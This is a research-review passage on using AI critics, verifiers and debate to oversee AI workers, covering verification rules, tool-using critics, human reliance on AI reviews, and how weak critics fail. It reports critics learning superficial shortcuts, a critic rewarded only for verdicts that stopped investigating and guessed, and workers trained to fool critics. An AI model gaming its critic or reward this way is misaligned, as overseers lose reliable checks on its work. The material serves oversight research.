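Pessimistic verification uses the second rule, rejecting a proof if any of several reviews finds an error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with majority voting on 300 graded solutions to olympiad problems. As the number of reviews increased, pessimistic verification improved steadily, while majority voting hardly changed.

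Huang and colleagues also found that repeated reviews by GPT-5-mini improved its verdicts more per token than longer reasoning did. One of their three test sets was *Hard2Verify*, so repeated reviews did better on the same solutions that had seemed to favor longer reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because they used another model and scored verdicts on whole proofs. Still, their finding makes the voting rule a likely reason for the flat result in Pandit and colleagues' experiment.

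*Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which describes a many-agent system for mathematical research, uses a similar rule. One concrete fatal defect is enough to reject a proof, even if other reviewers express general approval.

The rule depends on the quality of the objections. Huang and colleagues read cases in which their method had rejected a proof that the dataset labeled as correct. In 9 of 20 such rejections, GPT-5 had found critical errors that the graders had missed. Another 9 concerned minor errors, and 2 made no sense. Of 20 rejections by the much weaker Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 made no sense. A single objection from a weak critic is therefore a poor reason to reject a proof.

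### Checking each objection

*DeepSeekMath-V2* counts objections only after checking them. As its worker improved, the developers needed labels for new proofs that human experts had not scored. They used meta-verification in the following rule:

1. The critic writes n independent analyses of a proof, each with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the system runs m meta-verifications. The analysis counts as valid if a majority of them confirm its findings.
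3. If at least k valid analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
4. If no reported problem survives meta-verification, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the developers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

For example, suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Six analyses approve a proof and two score it 0 because of the same unjustified division. If at least three of the five meta-verifications confirm each objection, the proof gets 0, whereas a majority vote over the eight analyses would have labeled it correct. If the meta-verifications confirmed only one of the two objections, the rule would leave the proof unlabeled. The rule uses majority voting to check specific objections but not to search for flaws. In the last two rounds of training, it replaced human labeling entirely.

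For its hardest problems, *DeepSeekMath-V2* starts its search with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses per problem. It then revises the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one proof passes all 64 verifications.

If each verification has a 5% chance of catching a certain flaw, a proof with that flaw passes all 64 verifications only 4% of the time. But a flaw the critic cannot detect passes every time, and a search through hundreds of proofs may favor proofs with such flaws. The test also requires very few false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a correct proof would pass only 4% of the time, compared with 94% at a rate of 0.1%. Human experts gave the system's final proofs 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a university math competition, so hidden flaws rarely mattered there, but they may matter more on research problems.

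In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested several rules in a setting where valid proofs are rare and rejecting one is a serious loss. They capped the share of valid proofs that a critic could reject, then measured how many invalid ones it caught.

The OSVerify method splits a proof in half and each half in half again. A critic looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part, with the full text always available. A validator then rates each alleged error 16 times, each time as nonexistent, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the proof if the share of "substantial" ratings for any single error reaches a cutoff.

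The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each rule catches while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. The first three rules combine 16 reviews of the whole proof.

| Rule for rejecting a proof | gpt-oss-120b, Putnam | gpt-oss-120b, *Hard2Verify* | GPT-5 mini, Putnam | GPT-5 mini, *Hard2Verify* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any review objects | 0% | 1.8% | 0% | 82.9% |
| All reviews object | 19.7% | 33.3% | 34.6% | 50.9% |
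| Enough reviews object (best cutoff) | 38.4% | 69.2% | 58.1% | 82.9% |
| The validator confirms a specific error (OSVerify) | 70.4% | 84.7% | 82.9% | 85.7% |

The any-objection rule gets zeros where it rejected too many valid proofs to be credited with catching any flaws. The same rule ties for second place with GPT-5 mini on *Hard2Verify*, so whether it works depends on how often the critic objects to sound work. The researchers chose the best cutoffs on the test data, which makes the last two rows somewhat optimistic.

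When both methods used about 128,000 tokens per Putnam proof, OSVerify caught 86.2% of the invalid proofs and voting caught 41.4%, so OSVerify's advantage does not come from a larger budget. Training the validator raised OSVerify's rate to 94.8%. On *Hard2Verify*, validation took about half of all tokens, although there were only 3.4 alleged errors per solution on average.

Nie and colleagues also used the method, with stronger models, on a draft number theory paper about the Manin constant. It reported an error that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed. This is a single case, but it shows that many reviews can all miss the same error.

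### Investigating by running code

The critics above mostly read the work they judge, but a critic of software can also run the program, look at the result and decide what to try next. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a critic called Arbiter to do this for programming contests. Arbiter receives a problem and a program, and can make up to 30 tool calls before giving a verdict and a diagnosis. If it suspects a bug, it usually also writes code that generates an input on which the program should fail. It never sees the official tests or a reference solution.

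In one case, a program had to track the largest sum in any square window of a grid while the numbers in the grid increased. Arbiter worked out which windows each change affects and compared the program with a simple, slow version on 100,000 random tests. It then calculated the heaviest possible workload and built an input to time the program. The first input broke the rules of the task, so Arbiter corrected it and measured a running time of 0.088 seconds. After checking boundary cases, it accepted the program. Several short critiques would each have had to start this work over.

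The table compares three versions of the same 35-billion-parameter model. The token ranges cover four test sets.

| Version | Faulty programs exposed by a valid input | Output tokens per program |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 16.1% | 9,600–11,400 |
| Tools, no extra training | 40.6% | 48,000–70,000 |
| Tools and training (Arbiter) | 62.7% | 35,000–46,900 |

On every test set, one run of Arbiter exposed more faulty programs than eight attempts without tools, while writing roughly half as many tokens. On the hardest set, whose bugs had escaped the standard tests, a single attempt without tools succeeded 10.9% of the time. If eight such attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 60% of the time. The actual figure was below Arbiter's 50.7%, so the attempts tended to fail on the same programs.

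This is good evidence for investigation with tools, but it does not isolate the effect of depth versus breadth, because Arbiter also had extra training. Without that training, tools more than doubled the success rate but required about five times as many tokens.

Training can also teach a critic to stop investigating. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts, the average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. Most of the programs in the training data were faulty, so guessing "faulty" was usually rewarded. In another run, a constant penalty for long responses cut the median length from 17,200 to 12,900 tokens and the success rate from 62.3% to 59.1%. The final version applied the penalty only in certain phases of training.

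A long investigation can still end in a false alarm. *Veritas* (2026) has agents write a checking program for each task. On a set of command-line tasks, it accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Some of the other agents in the comparison guessed what the exact answer would be, then rejected a correct solution that differed from their guess.

An investigation is therefore more useful if someone else can repeat it. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) turns the claims in an agent's finished work into specific checks, runs them, and keeps the evidence with the verdict. In one case, the benchmark had accepted a program that violated a condition stated in the task, and this system produced an executable counterexample. The critic in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It runs code to find an input on which two programs give different answers, which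 shows that at least one is wrong but not which one.

For critics that search the web, the better use of the budget depends on the model. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) tested a verifier with more tool calls, forced longer reasoning, and several parallel runs. Parallel runs helped GLM-4.5 most and brought it to 42% on BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions, but other models responded differently.

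### When a critique is cut short

A long critique can run out of tokens or time before it reaches a verdict. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) reports what happened in such cases. The study is mostly about how models select and revise answers, but in one procedure a model critiques its own answer and then revises it.

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 99 of 100 programming problems on its first attempt and 98 after critique and revision. It lost the one problem because the critique broke off at its limit and the model then submitted an empty answer in place of a correct program. Keeping the original program would have restored the score with no extra computation. One problem is too little evidence to judge how often this happens, but the study contains a larger example of the same mistake.

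In that example, five models each wrote three programs for each of the same 100 problems, then judged which to submit. They submitted 376 correct programs out of a possible 500. The judging stage often returned no usable choice even though a correct program was available. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total to 437, turning an apparent loss of 8.6 percentage points compared with a single attempt into a gain of 3.6 points.

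Treating an unfinished critique as an approval would be the more dangerous mistake for oversight. A critic that stops at step 90 of the billing log has found no flaw in the other 110 steps only because it never read them. The system should record such a critique as missing, then rerun it or send the log to a person.

An agent that judges well can still score poorly if it often fails to give a verdict. In the *Veritas* comparison, an agent called pi had the highest agreement with the correct labels when it gave a verdict, scoring 0.671. But it gave no verdict on 67 of 189 pieces of work, and counting these as errors lowered its score to 0.048.

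Longer critiques are also more likely to exceed time or memory limits. In one of Deng and colleagues' training runs, the critic's responses kept getting longer. Over 100 training steps, the share of faulty programs on which it ran out of time rose from 4.5% to 17.7%, and the accuracy of its verdicts fell from 74.8% to 57.8%. Yang and colleagues could test critique and revision on only two of their five models, because the other three could not fit both an answer and a full-length critique in memory.

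### One path through a tree of arguments

Debate offers a way to investigate a question in depth without exploring every line of inquiry. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two models take turns making statements, and each statement allows many replies, so the possible debates form a tree. With five possible replies at each of six turns, the tree has 15,625 paths, but the judge reads only one.

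Suppose the worker claims that the billing migration is correct. The critic could object to many things but chooses the total for March. The worker answers that it matches the sum of the March invoices. The critic replies that the sum leaves out an invoice from 31 March, and the worker says that this invoice belongs to April. The critic then points out that the invoice's local time is 23:30 on 31 March. The judge only has to look at one date and the rule for assigning invoices to months, without reading arguments about the other 11 months.

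One path gives the same winner as a search of the whole tree if both models choose their best available statement at each turn. If the worker can answer the critic's strongest objection, it could also have answered the weaker ones, so the judge doesn't need to hear them. If the worker's best answer fails, its other answers would have failed too. *RLAC* replaces a full checklist with its critic's best allegation for the same reason. In debate, however, the worker can respond, and the dispute can narrow over several turns.

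A debate that follows a single path works only if the models can find their best statements and the judge can settle the point at the end of the path. It fails for obfuscated arguments, in which neither side can locate the false step. Smaller mistakes matter too, because the debate never returns to a branch that the critic passed over. If the critic must choose the right objection at three turns and has a 90% chance of doing so at each, it stays on the right path in only 73% of debates. With three independent debates, at least one stays on the right path 98% of the time. Repeating the debate doesn't help if the critic makes the same wrong choice every time.

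### A broad pass, then deep checks

A mixed schedule uses short critiques to decide where to look and saves long investigations for the best leads. Huang and colleagues' most efficient method, progressive verification, works roughly this way. A model reviews the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. It therefore spends little compute on obvious errors and more on proofs that pass the early reviews.

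GPT-5-mini caught about 68% of the flawed proofs in a single review and 84% with up to seven reviews per proof, but the share of correct proofs it accepted fell from 92% to 86%. The researchers also had Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad until they passed review. It scored 17 of 42 points with 12 reviews of the whole proof, and 22 with progressive verification, which used about 25% fewer tokens. Four of the five extra points came from one problem, so this second result is weak evidence.

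To compare three schedules for the billing log, suppose the budget is 160,000 tokens. A short critique uses 10,000 tokens, and a deep check, in which the critic runs scripts to test one suspicion, uses 20,000. Half of the flaws are visible on reading, and the critic notices each of these in a short critique with probability 0.6. The other half show up only when someone runs the scripts. In a short critique, the critic suspects each of these with probability 0.2 but cannot confirm it.

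The mixed schedule has three stages:

1. Eight short critiques use 80,000 tokens. The developer asks them for suspicions, including weak ones, and not for a verdict. At least one critique names a visible flaw almost every time and a hidden flaw 83% of the time. Together they also produce about four false suspicions.
2. The system merges duplicates and ranks the suspicions by how many critiques named them. A visible flaw usually comes first, because about five of the eight name it. A hidden flaw often has only one mention, so suppose it makes the top four 80% of the time.
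3. Four deep checks use the other 80,000 tokens. Each confirms a real flaw 90% of the time and a false suspicion 2% of the time.

The mixed schedule therefore confirms 90% of the visible flaws and 0.83 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 60% of the hidden ones.

A critic using only breadth writes 16 short critiques, each limited to flaws it can support and each with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the critic uses only depth, it picks one suspicion on a first reading and puts all its effort into investigating it. Suppose it picks the right suspicion as often as a short critique would, then confirms real flaws 95% of the time and false suspicions 2% of the time.

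| Schedule | Visible flaws found | Hidden flaws found | All flaws found | False alarms on sound logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 short critiques | 100% | 0% | 50% | 56% |
| One long investigation | 57% | 19% | 38% | 2% |
| 8 short critiques, then 4 deep checks | 90% | 60% | 75% | 8% |

These figures depend on the assumptions. If every flaw were visible and a quick test could settle each report, the 16 short critiques would be best. If the first reading always showed which suspicion to test, for example because the old and new totals differ, the developer could skip the broad pass. If a deep check took 80,000 tokens, the mixed schedule would have room for only one, and that check would rarely target a hidden flaw. A capable agent can also abandon an unproductive line of investigation and test another suspicion, which is in effect a mixed schedule within a single session.

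Deep checks can share work. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) groups related questions so that its investigator can reuse what it has already looked up. In one example, the investigator read a user's account data once and used it to judge two criteria separately. If three suspicions in the billing log concern the same script, one deep check can set up and run that script for all of them.

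Many short critiques work well for flaws that a reader can recognize from a small part of the work. In a proof from Barkallah and colleagues' experiments, an earlier result showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. The proof later relied on this result as if it showed that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. The checker needed only those two passages to find the error. Splitting the work into parts makes such flaws easier to see, but it can hide conflicts between the parts. *Stellar Colosseum* therefore also reviews the assembled proof for definitions that change between sections, missing cases and a conclusion that doesn't match the original problem.

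A long investigation suits flaws that appear only when someone carries out several steps. A typical example is a program that gives correct answers but becomes too slow on large inputs. The critic has to work out what makes the program slow, build an input that triggers the slowdown, and time the run. Programs that exceeded the time limit made up 12% to 30% of Arbiter's successes, depending on the test set.

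Neither approach is well suited to finding omissions. A critic looking for mistakes in the retailer's strategy paper may overlook the missing supplier whether it writes eight critiques or conducts one long investigation of the paper's claims.

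## Do critiques help the people who decide?

People who read a critic's reports usually find more flaws than they would on their own. But the reports rarely save time, and readers may pay less attention to whatever the reports leave out. The clearest gains come from systems that show evidence a person can check quickly.

### Early experiments with summaries

In the 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, reviewers read a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, such as the setting of a story, and listed every flaw they could find in the summary. Some reviewers also saw eight critiques written by a model. The same model wrote some of the summaries. People wrote the others, either honestly or with a hard-to-detect flaw that the researchers had asked them to include.

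Reviewers who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. In the deliberately misleading summaries, they found the intended flaw 45% of the time, up from 27% without the critiques. To check whether reviewers had accepted bad suggestions, the people who wrote the misleading summaries judged the listed flaws. They considered 71% valid when reviewers had critiques and 73% when they didn't. Most of the additional flaws were minor, but reviewers with critiques also found more serious ones. They took slightly longer because they had more to write.

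The critiques also led people to score the work lower. Reviewers found fault with 54% of the model's summaries without critiques and 78% with them, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Ratings like these can be used as a worker's reward, so a critic that influences reviewers can also influence what the worker learns.

The model seemed to detect some flaws that it didn't describe. Saunders and colleagues compared how well it could tell flawed summaries from sound ones with how well it could write a critique that people found helpful. It appeared to be better at telling the summaries apart, and the researchers found no clear sign that the gap was smaller in larger models. A reviewer who is told only that a summary is probably flawed still has to find the flaw.

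### CriticGPT and planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly on programs with planted bugs:

1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT and adds a subtle bug. In one example, a function that should create several separate lists instead creates several references to the same list, so changing one changes them all.
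2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor ranks four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one based on their own description.
4. A reward model learns to predict these rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to score well with it.

Because contractors know where the bug is, they can easily tell whether a critique found it. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better.

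Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on programs with naturally occurring bugs, and in over 80% on programs with planted bugs. The people who wrote the human critiques had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. However, a person had already noticed each of the natural bugs, so the 63% figure is weak evidence about bugs that people tend to miss.

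McAleese and colleagues also tested teams, in which a contractor started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. Contractors often deleted comments but seldom added any. The teams' critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, so the contractors helped mainly by removing false alarms.

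A search method called Force Sampling Beam Search controls how much the critic reports. It makes the critic quote suspicious passages and comment on them, draws 28 samples, and selects the critique with the highest value of:

reward model's score + λ × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.2 and one with five comments has a score of 0.6. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.4 and 1.1, so the method selects the shorter critique. With λ at 0.3, they are 1.8 and 2.1, so it selects the longer one. Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more invented problems and trivial complaints. Developers can adjust this balance without retraining the critic, but McAleese and colleagues could not say which balance is best for training a worker. Finding out would have required separate training data for each setting, which was too expensive.

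In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second reviewer said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second reviewers worked without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critic chose which answers were rechecked only in the first group, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of reading a critique.

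### When is a comment worth posting?

CriticGPT reviewed short programs and couldn't look at other files. OpenAI's later code reviewer, which Trębacz and colleagues described in December 2025, examines proposed changes to large software projects. It reviews every change in OpenAI's internal repositories, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

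The formula that Trębacz and colleagues use to weigh the benefit of a comment against its costs also gives a minimum confidence for posting one. Suppose a correct comment saves an engineer 30 minutes, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm costs another 10. If p is the chance that the comment is correct, its average value in minutes is:

30p − 5 − 10(1 − p) = 40p − 15

A comment saves time on average only if its chance of being correct is above 37.5%. At 50%, it saves an average of 5 minutes, and at 25%, it wastes 5.

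The threshold depends heavily on how long the check takes. If it takes 20 minutes instead of 5, the comment is worth posting only if its chance of being correct is above 75%. In a talk about the system, Trębacz recalled several comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong. She realized that the reviewer was right only after an hour of investigation. If a check takes an hour and the comment has an 80% chance of being correct, catching the bug has to save at least 78 minutes. Correct comments can also have negative value, such as those that point out a typo in someone's personal notes.

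Developers can instruct the reviewer to report only the most serious and certain bugs or to share as many findings as possible. This choice trades precision against recall, but better information can improve both. Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many important bugs but also raised many false alarms. In the billing example, a function that ignores time zones might look wrong in isolation but be harmless because another file has already converted the dates. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, GPT-5 caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms, and special training for code review improved the results further.

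### How often do people act on the comments?

When OpenAI's reviewer leaves a comment, the author changes the code 52.7% of the time. The rate is 53% for code written by people and 46% for code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These figures are only a rough guide to precision, because authors may ignore a correct comment or follow a wrong one. The lower rate for Codex could mean that more of the comments on its code were false alarms, or that people are less willing to revise code they didn't write.

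AI reviewers do worse in public projects. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. This measure is stricter than OpenAI's because it counts only replacement code that stayed in the final version. A measure closer to OpenAI's is how often a review comment led to any related change that developers kept. For human-written code, this happened in 24.5% of conversations started by an AI agent and 47.6% of those started by a person.

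AI agents made 88,011 suggestions and people made 25,673. Developers adopted about 14,500 from each group, leaving about 73,000 unadopted suggestions from the agents and about 11,000 from people. If developers read all of them, the agents' suggestions needed much more attention for the same number of adopted changes.

*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects accepted 45.2% of changes reviewed only by AI agents and 68.4% of those reviewed only by people. On many of the abandoned changes, the researchers classified most of the AI comments as noise. However, they did not measure noise in the comments on accepted changes, so they can't tell whether it contributed to the difference. People may also spend their time reviewing changes they already expect to accept, which would raise the acceptance rate for human review.

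### Why train two different critics?

OpenAI uses separate critics for training its coding models and for helping engineers. It favors recall in training and precision when helping engineers because, as Trębacz and colleagues argue, people stop using a reviewer they find too noisy.

Suppose a worker writes 1,000 programs, of which 100 are flawed. A sensitive critic catches 90% of the flawed programs but flags 20% of the sound ones. A cautious critic catches 60% of the flawed programs and flags 2% of the sound ones.

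| Critic | Flawed programs flagged | Sound programs flagged | Precision | Flawed programs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90 | 180 | 33% | 10 |
| Cautious | 60 | 18 | 77% | 40 |

Under the assumptions above, the sensitive critic's reports fall short of the 37.5% threshold, so showing all of them to engineers would waste time on average. In training, however, the sensitive critic would let only 10 flawed programs earn a reward, while the cautious critic would let 40 through. Its 180 false alarms would make the reward less accurate, but no engineer would have to investigate them.

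False alarms can still harm training if they follow a pattern. If the critic keeps objecting to ordinary code, a worker might learn to write overly cautious code. Critics used in training can also receive extra information about the task, while a reviewer for engineers often has to infer what the author intended. These are further reasons for OpenAI to train the two separately.

*RTLReviewBench* supports the emphasis on precision for human users. It identifies false rejections as the error most likely to make an AI reviewer of chip designs unusable. In its experiments, the most effective improvement was asking for the reasoning before the verdict.

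In OpenAI's test of its reviewer on known bugs, a larger computing budget mainly reduced false alarms. When the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by humans. Codex and the reviewer are the same underlying model, so shared blind spots may have contributed to this difference.

The test did not count new bugs that the reviewer found, so a larger budget could be more useful than the results suggest. People would have to check the new findings to confirm this.

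### Do reviewers work better or faster?

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues asked 29 developers to each review three programs with planted problems. Each developer was to review one program without help, one starting from a review by ChatGPT, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers presented as AI-written. Eighteen developers completed all three reviews.

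| Starting point | Planted problems in a typical final review | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 50% | 42 minutes |
| ChatGPT's review | 50% | 56 minutes |
| Complete list of planted problems | 100% | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted problems on average, so developers who started from them added few others. They mostly commented on the lines ChatGPT had mentioned. Their reviews listed more problems in total, but the extra ones were usually less serious. Neither kind of assistance saved time, and the differences were too uncertain to show that assistance slowed people down.

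With only 72 reviews, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also used a version of GPT-4, which is much weaker than current models. The result for the complete list suggests that developers would pass on the findings of a much better critic. But that list contained no false alarms, so the result doesn't show whether developers would notice them.

Extra material can slow reviewers down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a trial at Meta in which a model suggested code changes in response to reviewers' comments. Reviews took longer when reviewers saw these suggestions, because they felt responsible for checking them. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the suggestions for reviewers and showed them expanded only to the code's authors.

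An experiment with legal documents had a better result. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether requests for default judgments, which courts can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, met a list of requirements. With an assistant that cited relevant passages, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24% to 34% faster. The citations may have helped because the requirements were fixed and people could quickly look up each passage. People can seldom check a critique of a long business strategy so easily.

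### Evidence or a verdict?

*READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI models together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving people only the cases they could judge better than the model could.

In a fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, a model searched the web and judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. This task is broader than a critic's, but people still have to decide how much to trust the model. It was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the humans were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using human votes for these sentences and the model's verdicts for the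 rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested nine kinds of assistance with the uncertain sentences. The table shows how accurate individual raters were when the model's own verdict was right and when it was wrong.

| What raters saw | Model was right | Model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |

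The model's verdict and reasoning helped people most when the model was right but misled them when it was wrong. Evidence alone was the only assistance that helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When groups of raters who saw only evidence judged the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%.

Some of that increase may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, with more experienced raters, the combined system reached 90.3% without any assistance. Showing raters evidence no longer measurably helped, and showing them the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Assistance that helps beginners can therefore stop helping, or even do harm, as they improve.

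### Two opposing advisers

Debate gives people a second argument to compare with the first. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read arguments by AI models, and chose again.

People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% to 57.6% accuracy. Those with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. Random guessing would have scored 50%. Because the two groups started from different levels, comparing their gains favors debate more than comparing their final scores does. The best result came from weighted votes among several people who had read a debate, which raised accuracy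 from 45.8% to 65.3%.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), found a similar pattern for claims about COVID-19. Debate improved people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser reduced it by 1.3%. That adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the comparison is harsher on single advisers than it would be with a critic trained to be accurate. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, opposing reports prevented over-reliance but did not make raters more accurate.

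In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. A method that helps people may therefore not help when another model makes the decision.

### When the critic reports nothing

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that people make when they rely too much on automation. They can follow incorrect advice, or they can miss problems that the system didn't report. Better precision reduces the first but may encourage the second, because people learn to trust a critic that is seldom wrong.

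Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 programs are flawed and that an engineer reading them without a critic would catch half of the flawed ones, missing 50. A critic that catches 60% misses 40. If the engineer still reads the unflagged programs and catches half of those 40, only 20 get through. If the engineer stops reading the unflagged programs, all 40 get through. If the engineer stops reading them and the critic catches only 40%, 60 get through, more than with no critic. The critic could have perfect precision in each case.

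In her talk, Trębacz said that people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe. The company has seen fewer accepted changes that later needed bug fixes, which is encouraging. But without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the reviewer contributed or how many additional bugs people would have caught by reading more carefully.

People can also feel sure of work they have barely tested. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised a coding agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. They were often highly confident even when they missed these defects, and many of their checks were too general to reveal them. The experiment did not study critics, but it suggests that a person's confidence is a poor reason to skip a check.

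People who judge critiques do not always check them fully themselves. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One wrote that they had used Claude Code to check a criticism of a paper's code. Another said a criticism seemed correct but that they had not read all of the code. In such cases, a person's approval may add little independent evidence.

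AI suggestions can also make people's judgments more alike. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators assigned labels to quotations, a task with no clearly correct answers. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap between their labels and GPT-4's rose by 40% or more. GPT-4 would look more accurate if developers evaluated it against these labels than against labels people chose independently. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports that four reviewers who read the same AI critique of a paper gave it scores of 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four scores are too few to show that the critique caused the agreement.

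One remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the model's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, and Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers inspect the code before reading an automated review. This won't save time, but it lets the critic add to what the person found without first directing their attention.

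## Where does this kind of oversight fail?

Online training exposes a critic to the worker's latest mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee that the critic can recognize them. A critic that detects a problem may be unable to locate it, or may report a flaw that nobody can confirm. A judge with a consistent bias can draw the wrong conclusion even from a correct report. The worker and the critic may also share the same weaknesses, because developers often build both from one model.

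### When the critic is weaker than the worker

A critic that is weaker than the worker may learn to recognize superficial features instead of flaws. This happened in an experiment in *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026). The worker received a question and a finished answer, and wrote reasoning that could have led to that answer, in the style of Qwen models. The critic saw this imitation next to genuine reasoning by a Qwen model and had to tell them apart. Wang first tried a critic smaller than the worker, and it learned shortcuts within a few hundred training steps. It scored well on pairs it had never seen, but its verdicts gave the worker nothing to learn from.

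Suppose the imitations often begin with the same phrase. A critic that looks only for that phrase also does well on new pairs, because the same worker wrote them. The worker can learn to drop the phrase without learning anything about reasoning.

Wang switched to a critic at least as large as the worker and trained the two together for five rounds. Another model, GPT-6.1-Sol, estimated how likely each text was to be genuine. Its average estimate for the worker's texts rose from 0.54 to 0.68, compared with 0.66 for genuine ones. When the critic picked the best of four imitations, the average reached 0.82. An imitation can't be more genuine than a genuine text, so the critic was probably selecting for features that GPT-6.1-Sol associates with genuine reasoning. *TraceForge* gives no figures for the smaller critic, so it doesn't show how large a critic has to be.

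*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. A small critic model criticized a larger worker model's answer, and the worker then revised it. The critics had 3.8 or 1.7 billion parameters, and the workers had 14 or 8 billion. The tests were GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions), IFEval (following precise instructions) and 60 AIME competition problems. In the last two columns, a task counts as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

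| Test | One attempt, no critique | One attempt, with critique | Any of 16, no critique | Any of 16, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

With one attempt, the gain on AIME is two problems. The GPQA gain over 16 attempts is larger but hard to interpret, because 16 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 99% of the time. The critiques may only have made the worker's answers more varied.

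The experiment also lacks a condition in which the worker revises its answer without a critique. Jin and colleagues did test critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With four attempts per task, these critiques lowered the GPQA result from 74.8% to 68.2%. But on IFEval they raised the result from 72.3% to 81.6%, compared with 84.6% for ordinary critiques, so much of the gain there probably came from having a second try.

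Wang's critic must give a correct verdict, and training rewards the worker for fooling it. Jin and colleagues' critic only advises a worker that is trying to answer correctly and can ignore poor suggestions. A reminder to check a boundary case can help such a worker even if the critic couldn't solve the problem itself. That kind of help gives little reason to expect that a weak critic would catch a stronger worker that benefits from hidden mistakes.

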